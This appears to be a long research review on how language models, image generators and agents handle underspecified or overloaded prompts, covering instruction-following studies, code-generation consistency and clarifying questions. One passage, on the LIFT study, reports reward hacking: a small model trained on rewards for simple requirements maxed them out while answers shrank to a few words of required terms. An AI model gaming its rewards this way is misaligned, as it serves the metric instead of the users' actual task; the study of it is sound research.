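The main experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the captioning model LLaVA. It began with 100 prompts, according to Particle.news' *AI Image Loops Collapse Into 12 Generic Motifs, Study Finds*. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) quotes one about someone alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language. The researchers ran each prompt at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

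All the runs ended in generic pictures, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". The paper's summary, posted online by a user called bikenaga, reports just 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Particle.news also lists city scenes at night, rustic buildings and sports.

Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same convergence with four other image generators and four other captioning models. It also appeared with more randomness and with longer, more elaborate starting prompts. Hintze attributes it largely to the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph.

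Some runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds. The pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but a run sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. A motif can therefore last for a long time without being permanent.

A similar loop seemed to settle much faster in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026). From the second round, the similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75, where 1 means identical. But small changes between consecutive pictures can add up to a large one, so this measure alone can't show that a loop has stopped drifting.

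Unlike an ordinary request, these loops lose any detail missing from the picture or its caption, because the captioning model receives the picture but not the original prompt. If each round kept 90% of the original details, about 12% would remain after 20 rounds and almost none after 100. The models would fill the gaps with their defaults. In the viral copy chains, by contrast, each round passed on the picture itself.

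Someone asking ChatGPT for a better picture can repeat the original request, reject a bad result or stop after the first one. In Hintze's loops, the generator used the starting prompt only once, so even a long prompt couldn't keep later pictures on the original subject. Adding that prompt to every new caption would test whether its loss was the main cause of the drift. If it was, the pictures should stay with the eight-page book. If they still turned into lighthouses, the models would be overriding a prompt included in every caption.

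## Experiments with missing and complete requirements in text and code

Text and code are easier to check than pictures. A program can count the words in an essay or run a function on test inputs and get the same result every time. Researchers can therefore list requirements, leave some out of the prompt and see which of those a model meets anyway.

### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues did this for three jobs a company might give a language model: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They took some possible requirements from prompts on the internet and had a language model propose others, based on ways each job could go wrong and on mistakes in real outputs. Three people then picked the requirements they considered important, which left 20 for each job.

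Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 requirements. One prompt stated numbers 1 to 10, the next stated 2 to 11, and so on, wrapping around from 20 to 1, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Because every prompt stated ten requirements, comparing prompts with and without a particular one shows the effect of stating it, separately from the effect of making the prompt longer.

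The researchers then judged the outputs with an automatic check for each requirement. Some checks were short programs, and for the rest a language model followed a written plan. On a sample that the researchers also judged by hand, the language model's judgments matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at worst. In 41.1% of cases, though, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

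The models were much better at guessing unstated formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, than conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs. They reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases for formatting requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. Training can easily make a summary the default because it suits almost any explanation, but a warning about the weather matters only for certain trips, and a model that hasn't been told to give one often won't.

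Many requirements in existing prompts may be unnecessary, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts without being given them. Developers evidently find it hard to tell which instructions a model needs.

Relying on a default is also risky, because defaults can change when a model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. An update had a 5.9% chance of lowering the success rate of an unstated requirement by more than 20%, almost twice the chance for a stated one. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Large drops were still fairly rare, but a developer who hadn't changed the prompt might not think to look for one.

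Looking at a few outputs won't reliably reveal a missing requirement either. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs, N, a developer must read to find the problem with probability P:

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it on those inputs, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the developer always notices, each output has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The developer would then have to read 29 outputs to be 95% sure of finding it, and would have only a 41% chance after reading five.

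### Nineteen requirements at once

Stating every requirement in a prompt doesn't ensure that a model will meet them all. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

At 85%, GPT-4o meets about 16 of the 19 requirements, which may be enough for a product description but not for someone who needs all 19. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet every requirement in about one answer out of 22 (0.85^19 = 0.046), and Llama 3.3 in about one out of 75.

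Some of the requirements conflicted, such as when making a product description easier to skim interfered with other formatting rules. But even without an obvious conflict, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, and Llama 3.3 became 63.9% less likely to mention transport. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to a limited ability to follow instructions, which largely restates the problem.

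Developers still have a reason to write detailed prompts. In the prompts with ten requirements, the models still did much better on the requirements that the prompt stated. But developers need to choose carefully which ones to leave out.

Yang and colleagues built an optimiser to answer this. It treats each requirement as either stated in the prompt or left out. Twenty requirements allow just over a million combinations, far too many to test, so the optimiser tries a few, compares which requirements appear in the better and worse prompts, and uses the comparison to choose what to try next.

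Each prompt's score is its average success rate on all the requirements, including those it doesn't state. Suppose a model starts with a summary 99% of the time without being told. Leaving out the instruction to do so would barely change the score, and it may help the model follow the other instructions. The weather warning instruction should stay, because leaving it out would lower the score.

They compared this with a second optimiser, which uses the same kind of score but rewrites the prompt, for example by grouping related requirements. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3.

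| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 requirements, as first written | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 tokens |
| Optimiser that chooses what to leave out | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 tokens |
| Optimiser that rewrites the prompt | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 tokens |

Leaving requirements out nearly halved the length of the prompt and raised the score by 3.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from product descriptions. For travel advice, neither optimiser made a difference distinguishable from the ordinary variation between prompts.

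OpenAI's prompt-improvement tool, which doesn't use outputs, made the prompts two to four times as long. The scores changed by −0.5 to +2 points.

The optimisers need an automatic check for every requirement, which is reasonable for a company that will use one prompt thousands of times but isn't much help to a parent with one photograph. The best selection also depends on the model, so a developer would have to repeat the search after an update.

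### Newer models and longer lists

Yang and colleagues published their study in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics series, in July 2026, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Several 2026 studies test newer models.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with one to 12 instructions per prompt. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e" at all. Programs did all of the checking. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any one instruction in a prompt with k instructions was close to:

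72% × 0.922^(k−1)

The average rate at which models followed each instruction fell fairly slowly, to 41% with eight instructions, but they followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The failures were nearly independent, so the chance of following every instruction is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. Even a model that follows each instruction 90% of the time would follow all eight only 43% of the time.

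Models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.5, the best of them, followed every instruction more than half the time until the prompt contained seven instructions. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

As the number of instructions grew, performance on structural ones, such as writing an exact number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as performance on instructions about particular words. Avoiding one forbidden word stayed easy however many other instructions there were, but a word count can go wrong anywhere in the text.

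Vasileva also tried some remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan first didn't help. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts, let it handle only one or two more instructions. The five attempts gave about two-fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given, because a model often failed in the same way each time.

These figures probably understate how well the models handle ordinary requests, since few people need an essay without the letter "e". Limits on output length also caused some of the low scores. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva allowed it a longer output.

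Results were better in a test with more ordinary documents. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents from an outline, with separate requirements for each section. In a document about ice hockey championships, for example, the section on history had to be in German, cover the first official tournament and use the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on average, where 1 means meeting every requirement.

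Other prompts in the test had no outline, and every requirement applied to the whole document. These prompts contained far fewer requirements, but GPT-5.5 scored only 0.71 on them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did best with 0.84. The small model GPT-5 nano did better without outlines, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.59 with them. The small model seems to struggle mainly with large numbers of requirements, while the strong models seem to have more trouble when all the requirements apply to the same text.

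This is some reason to attach each instruction to the part of the document it concerns. But the prompts with and without outlines asked for different documents, so the outline may not explain the whole gap. Goldstein and colleagues also didn't check all the requirements against each other for contradictions, so a perfect score may sometimes have been impossible.

*LIFT* also gives partial credit, whereas Vasileva counted an answer as a success only if it followed every instruction. This explains much of why GPT-5.5 looks so much better in *LIFT* than in Vasileva's study.

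Goldstein and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an existing set of prompts with rewards for simple requirements, such as including certain words, but not for the task itself. The rewards reached their maximum, while the typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and eventually to 18. Some answers contained little except the required words. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes this kind of loss. The loss didn't happen when the rewards also covered the content of the document.

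Scores fall further as lists get longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules in different formats and positions. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the list's format or position.

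Extra requirements can also make a model worse at its main task. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, adding a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini had to follow rules for replacing certain words with others in a meaningless text. It got 95% of the replacements right with about 37 rules, or with about 18 when every word needed replacing. The number of instructions alone is a poor measure of how hard a prompt is to follow, since an older, smaller model can follow 37 trivial rules fairly well while GPT-5.5 struggles with seven awkward ones.

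### Ten identical programs

One might expect a model to interpret an unclear request differently each time. Some coding tools rely on this. They generate several programs from the same request, run them on the same inputs and ask the user a question if the results differ.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. They used versions of 378 tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs gave the same results on every test input. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse.

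One of the original MBPP tasks already had this problem. The task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 5, 7.5 and "cat", the answer could be 7.5, the largest number, or 5, the largest whole number. Claude consistently wrote code to find the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

A model can produce consistent output from an unclear request, because consistency depends on the model's probabilities and not on how many different outputs would satisfy the request. Suppose a prompt asks for a wedding cake without specifying the icing color, and the model makes the icing white 99% of the time. Ten cakes would then all be white in about 90% of trials (0.99^10), whatever color the customer wanted.

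Ten samples can also miss an interpretation that the model sometimes produces. If an interpretation appears 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten samples will contain it. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 identical samples to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of future programs would behave differently. Even then, the user would learn only that the model rarely produces another interpretation.

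Collapse is harmless if the programs do what the user wanted. But for 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, all ten programs were identical and wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. Here, "wrong" means that the program didn't match an intention that the altered description no longer fully stated. A human programmer might have guessed wrong too, but could also have noticed the gap and asked.

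To test whether questions would help, Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini ask one whenever the programs it wrote gave different answers. A second language model, which was given the intended solution, played the user. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, the programs all gave the same wrong answer from the start, so the model never asked a question.

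The model asked about differences between its own programs, so if every program misread the task in the same way, it might ask about an unimportant special case instead of the misreading.

The altered tasks contain deliberate flaws, and real users may leave out different things. Collapse also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random token choice is. When Richter and Papadakis raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of original MBPP tasks on which GPT-4.1-mini was consistently wrong fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. More randomness therefore reveals some misunderstandings, but not most of them.

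### When vaguer prompts produce better code

Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, found that more detailed prompts raised accuracy on reasoning problems. GPT-4 wrote 30 detailed problems, then rewrote each in a moderate and a vague version. The detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vague ones 57. GPT-4's accuracy was 60% on the vague versions, 70% on the moderate ones and 83% on the detailed ones. The smaller o3-mini scored 34%, 51% and 68% on the same versions.

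The benefit depended on the type of problem. Accuracy rose from 45% to 92% on mathematics but only from 52% to 54% on decision-making. Kim suggests that mathematics needs precise guidance, but that too much detail can restrict a model's reasoning about open-ended decisions.

A simpler explanation for the mathematics result is that GPT-4, which Kim told to "remove guidance and constraints", may have removed facts needed to solve the problems. For example, "How far does a train go in three hours at 80 km/h?" can't be answered if it is shortened to "How far does the train go?" Nobody checked the rewritten problems by hand, so it isn't clear how many were still solvable.

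The result for decision-making is also weak because each category had only six problems. If a model answered each problem once, one more correct answer would raise its accuracy by 17 points. The study shows that a model often fails when it gets less information, but it can't show that extra guidance helps a model that already has all the facts.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes to many more problems. Each change removed one requirement, replaced precise words with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors. Ten models attempted the original and altered versions of tasks from HumanEval, which has short descriptions, and LiveCodeBench, which has much fuller ones. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved.

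| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Precise words replaced with vaguer ones | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A HumanEval task states its requirements in about 230 characters, usually only once. A LiveCodeBench task has a description, numerical limits, rules for the input and output, and several worked examples. If one sentence is missing, the model can often recover the information from another part of the task.

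This resolves much of the disagreement with Kim. Removing a fact from a prompt can make the task impossible if the fact appears only once, but may not matter if the prompt repeats it. Richter and Papadakis also found much smaller losses on tasks that included examples.

However, the comparison doesn't prove that redundancy is the cause. LiveCodeBench tasks are also harder, and models are more likely to have seen HumanEval's tasks during training. A better test would remove the examples from LiveCodeBench prompts and repeat the experiment. If redundancy protects the models, losing a requirement should then reduce performance more.

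The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small because gains and losses on individual tasks nearly cancel out. With vaguer wording, a typical model solved 41 tasks that it had failed before, but failed 43 that it had solved.

Less detail helped in one task, which was to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The correct method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest route between any two cities. The original prompt mentioned that no road was longer than a billion units, and the model subtracted only the longest single road, getting 14 instead of 11. It used the correct method once that line was removed.

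Akli and colleagues think the limit triggered a memorised shortcut that didn't fit the problem. In another task, changing "currency" to "resource" led the model to work through a chain of exchanges in the right direction. They found similar patterns in other tasks. Woolf's detailed request for faster code may be a related case. It led Claude to add up digits in the wrong base.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing which programs had improved. Each model also gave only one answer per prompt, with the randomness turned off. A small change in wording can change such a model's answer even if the words have no special connection to the mistake.

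As evidence of a consistent effect, Akli and colleagues cite 47 cases in which at least two models did better and none did worse after the prompt was made vaguer (33 cases) or lost requirements (14 cases). But if the gains and losses for each of the ten models had fallen at random across the 1,055 tasks, about 65 cases would have met the same standard. The 47 cases therefore don't show that the original wording was at fault.

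Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes. For the road problem, researchers could generate 50 programs with the billion-unit limit and 50 without it, then try the same limit in different words. If the wrong method appeared mainly with the original wording, the evidence for a misleading cue would be much stronger.

### Leaving out the task itself

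Many studies have found that rewording a prompt can change a language model's accuracy considerably. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this effect to prompts that never explain the task. A minimal prompt might contain only a film review and the word "Sentiment:". An instruction prompt would tell the model to classify the review as positive or negative and to answer with one of those words.

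They wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for every dataset and tested them on ten small models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% among the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% among the instruction prompts. Explaining the task therefore removed roughly nine-tenths of the variation but raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so its main benefit was to make accuracy depend less on the exact wording.

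The models' probabilities may explain why. Researchers often classify a text by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels as the next token. After a minimal prompt, Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities between about 10^−5 and 10^−31. The model was predicting how the text might continue, and "positive" and "negative" were both very unlikely, but the researchers took the slightly more likely label as the model's answer.

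An answer can be reliable even when its probability is low. If "positive" is consistently a thousand times as likely as "negative", the comparison can work well even when both probabilities are tiny. Some models classified film reviews accurately with low label probabilities. But across the prompts, accuracy tended to be higher when label probabilities were higher, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.76 in the three models for which the researchers report them.

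Instruction prompts didn't help everywhere. On AG News, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, they often did worse than minimal prompts. Two models also did worse with instruction prompts on other text-classification datasets. This happened mostly with base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

The size of the effect on multiple-choice questions may also depend on how Pecher and colleagues assembled the prompts. When they couldn't find ten sufficiently different ones, mostly for instruction prompts, they had GPT-4o write more. If GPT-4o's versions resembled each other, the models would have had less variation in wording to respond to.

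Adding examples worked more consistently than rewriting the instructions. Pecher and colleagues put two labelled examples of each category in the prompt, such as two positive and two negative film reviews. Across the models and datasets, this gave the largest gains in accuracy and reductions in variation, especially for models trained to follow instructions. It also helped minimal prompts, because a few labelled reviews show a model what the task is even when nothing else in the prompt describes it.

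## Experiments on agents given incomplete tasks or long instruction files

An image generator that misreads a request produces one wrong picture, but an agent can keep working from its mistake for an hour. For example, a company might ask an agent to calculate April's pay from "the attendance file" when the folder contains two. If the agent opens the wrong one, every total in its spreadsheet will be wrong, and so will the pay figures it emails to staff, which the company can't unsend.

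Small gaps also add up over a long task, just as a long list of instructions gives a model more chances to break one.

Unlike an image generator, an agent can look things up. It could open both attendance files and see that only one covers April. Missing information causes problems when the agent can't find it or doesn't realise that it should look.

### Deleted, vague and generic instructions

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage by removing information from tasks that agents could already complete, or at least get halfway through. A language model split each task into pieces of four kinds: the goal, constraints, inputs such as files, and background context. It favoured removing pieces that the task depended on and that an agent couldn't easily guess.

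The method can remove a piece in three ways. One of the tasks is to format a spreadsheet:

| Version | Colour of the header cells | Position of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Deleted | No colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

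Gemini 3 Flash made three attempts at each altered office task, with about 230 tasks of each type. It succeeded at least once on 30% of the deleted versions, 28% of the generic ones and 19% of the vague ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas it may notice a complete omission. This explanation is plausible, but the result comes from one model and variations on only 13 tasks. If it holds more widely, "make this better" could mislead agents in the same way, because it also sounds like a complete instruction.

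For the main experiment, the researchers used deletion only. They ran agents several times on each altered task and classified the gap by what happened:

| Class | Result of the attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All of them failed |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, but they ended in different ways |
| Benign | They all ended in the same success |
| New task | They all failed the original test in the same way, but did what the altered request asked |

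They discarded the new tasks. "Find me all users", for example, is a clear request, even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

Judging a gap in a task by its effect on results is better than judging it by the wording, but a few attempts may be too few to judge it reliably. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, which would make the gap look outcome-critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 45% of the coding tasks classed as outcome-critical without any help.

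The final collection has 285 altered tasks from three existing tests. In one version of the experiment, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the missing information and answered only questions about it. The table shows the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use outside software tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

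| Model | Complete task | With a gap | With a gap, questions allowed | Attempts in which the model asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models score 100% on the complete tasks because the researchers chose tasks that those models had already completed. They also chose the mix of gaps, half of which were outcome-critical, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary request fails. On the outcome-critical gaps, asking questions raised the success rate from 8–14% to 52–76%. On the benign gaps, the models succeeded at least 90% of the time without asking anything.

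On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet did better than GPT-5.2 without the missing information, but GPT-5.2 did better overall because it asked for it. On office tasks, questions added only 4–7 points for any model, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts.

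On the coding tasks, success fell further when part of the goal was missing (to 57–64%) than when an input was missing (to 78–91%). An agent can search a project for the right file, but the user's purpose may not be written there. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, though, missing inputs lowered success about as much as missing goals did.

### Reports that answer a different question

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at what users of these agents leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and reworded their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The additions were mostly limits on scope, such as a place or period (45% of the 176),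 precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions, replacing technical terms with general ones. An AI judge scored each report by how well it answered the original question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on a test called ResearchQA:

| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope limits | No precise terms | None of the three |
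|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Of the individual types of detail, removing the precise terms lowered scores the most on two tests, by 26–29% on ResearchQA and 17–22% on the second. On a third test, removing the scope limits lowered scores slightly more, by 7–18%. Removing everything lowered scores by 26–65%, depending on the agent and the test. These comparisons are approximate because technical terms could be removed only from questions that contained them. The figures for preferences are the least certain because only 27 of the ResearchQA questions stated any.

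One original question was how temperature affects the traps made by *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. With only "a fungus" in place of the species name, DR Tulu's report covered other species and even structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another question was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the report was mainly about patients coughing up blood.

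Vaguer terms didn't always lower the score. One question was how sodium hydroxide improves zeolite, a mineral that absorbs gases. The rewrite replaced these terms with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent". The agent still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolite, presumably because they are such common examples, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

A report with a low score here may still have been a good answer to the broader question the agent received. The proportion of citations that supported the text barely changed, so a user who checked the sources would find nothing wrong. Someone who knows little about the subject might never notice that the report was about the wrong kind of bleeding.

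In the search records, agents missing all three kinds of information switched more often between aspects of the topic and narrowed their searches less often. More of their search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training. They also found more new documents but made no more use of them in later searches, so the extra searching didn't make up for the missing information.

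### Standing instructions for coding agents

One way to avoid gaps is to write down everything an agent might need. More than 60,000 open-source projects now include a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of each task. It usually describes how the code is organised, which commands build and test it, and what conventions to follow.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted every task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a language model. The agents also attempted 300 tasks, with and without a model-written file, from better-known projects that had no file.

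| File | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, better-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Model-written, 12 smaller projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers' own, 12 smaller projects | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is clearly different from chance, although agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones. The model-written files increased cost by much more than chance would explain.

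The agents did act on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and read it again even though the text was already in its prompt.

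This experiment may underestimate the value of the files. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 138 tasks as detailed descriptions with precise specifications, which left fewer gaps for the files to fill. They also scored the code only on whether it passed its tests, which misses other benefits to a team, such as an agent following the naming-style instructions in a file.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about cost. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell by 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

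The two studies disagree less than these percentages suggest. Lulla and colleagues found no significant change in the total amount of text the model read and wrote, which also affects the price. Their tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines in five files. On such a task, the agent may spend most of its effort finding the right place to edit, and a good description of the project could shorten that search.

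Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests instead that the studies disagree because they used different agents, so tasks that tested one agent well were too easy or too hard for the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model. Codex's average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, though both figures have a wide margin of error.

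Khatri's own experiment had 288 runs, with Claude Code and Codex working on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of its runs without an instruction file and 56% with one, while Codex's success rate fell from 59% to 57%. When an agent nearly succeeded, it usually failed for lack of skill. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The project's AGENTS.md file couldn't have supplied that skill. However, Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

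One of Khatri's three projects shows how a file can save time. Its AGENTS.md file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its average running time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This covers only five tasks, and Codex didn't get any faster, but a plausible explanation is that the warning gave the agent information it would otherwise have learned only by waiting. An instruction to run more tests, on the other hand, adds work. A file's effect on running time should therefore depend on which of these it contains.

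### Questions instead of guesses

An instruction file covers only the questions its author thought of, but an agent can also ask the user questions as it works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents underspecified versions of real software problems. Letting the agents ask the user for information improved their performance by up to 74% compared with working alone.

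Some questions are worth more than others. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as:

value = expected usefulness of the best result after the answer − expected usefulness of the best result now

In the earlier example of the holiday photograph, the parent wanted better exposure with probability 0.79, retouched faces with probability 0.17 and a new style with probability 0.04. Suppose the right kind of edit is worth 1 and the wrong kind is worth 0. Without asking, the best choice is to fix the exposure, which has an expected value of 0.79. Asking which of the three the parent wants would raise the expected value to 1, so the question is worth 0.21. Asking for the children's names would be worth nothing, because no answer would change the edit.

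M R and colleagues used this idea to train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and gave the full description to another model, which played the user. Qwen got a higher reward when its final prompt included more of the hidden details.

Training made Qwen better at asking about hidden details. When it could ask one question per detail, the share it recovered rose from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so its guessing had not improved.

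The researchers then tested it on 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained model produced closer matches than the original while asking fewer questions and taking less of people's time.

Qwen was worse at deciding when to stop. In the tests with simulated users, it tended to stop too early when the choice was left to it, and it recovered 7–13 points less of the hidden detail. In the human study, the participants chose when to stop, so that study doesn't show whether Qwen could choose well.

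The people in the study also had the unusual advantage of seeing the picture they wanted. A parent who types "make this better" may have no answer to a question about colour temperature, so showing two versions of the photograph might work better than asking.

### Assumptions the user can see

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built image agents that ask questions and show the user their assumptions. Given a request for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the agent builds a "belief graph" of the things likely to be in the picture. The graph might include several possible cuisines and a 35% probability of a fork, which the user never mentioned. Each item also has an importance score, since the type of food probably matters more than the type of wood. The user can correct the graph directly or answer questions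 about it.

Hahn and colleagues compared three agents that chose questions in different ways. The first multiplied each item's uncertainty by its importance and asked about the item with the highest product. The second gave the graph to a language model and let it write the question. The third didn't use the graph to choose questions, and instead told the language model to ask short, relevant questions that would reduce its uncertainty and not repeat anything.

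The third agent did best on almost every measure. After it asked a simulated user 15 questions, its pictures scored 1.8 to 2.7 times as high for matching the full description as pictures made from the short prompt alone. The first agent sometimes asked pointless questions, such as whether there would be a cake after the user had mentioned one. So an explicit list of assumptions doesn't guarantee good questions, especially if the importance scores are wrong, though the list may still be useful to the person reading it.

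The human ratings were less favorable to the agents than the automatic scores. Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred the agents' pictures in more than 80% of cases. But the judges ranked four pictures, three of them from agents, so an agent's picture would have come first 75% of the time by chance. An agent's picture ranked first for content in 79–87% of cases, depending on the set of images. The advantage was clearer for style, at 84–97%.

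More questions didn't always help either. Two of the measures levelled off or fell after about ten questions.

One reason to show assumptions in a graph like this may be that the user can correct the fork before the agent draws anything. The deep research agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment sometimes stated an assumption too, but then went ahead and wrote the whole report. In three of four conditions, those reports lost more points than reports by agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. The agents may have stated assumptions when the question was especially unclear, so stating them probably didn't cause the larger losses.

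### Gaps that models don't notice

Wen and colleagues found that agents usually showed no sign of noticing a problem. Even when the question lacked all three kinds of information, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification only 13–18% of the time, and the other two agents did so at most 2% of the time.

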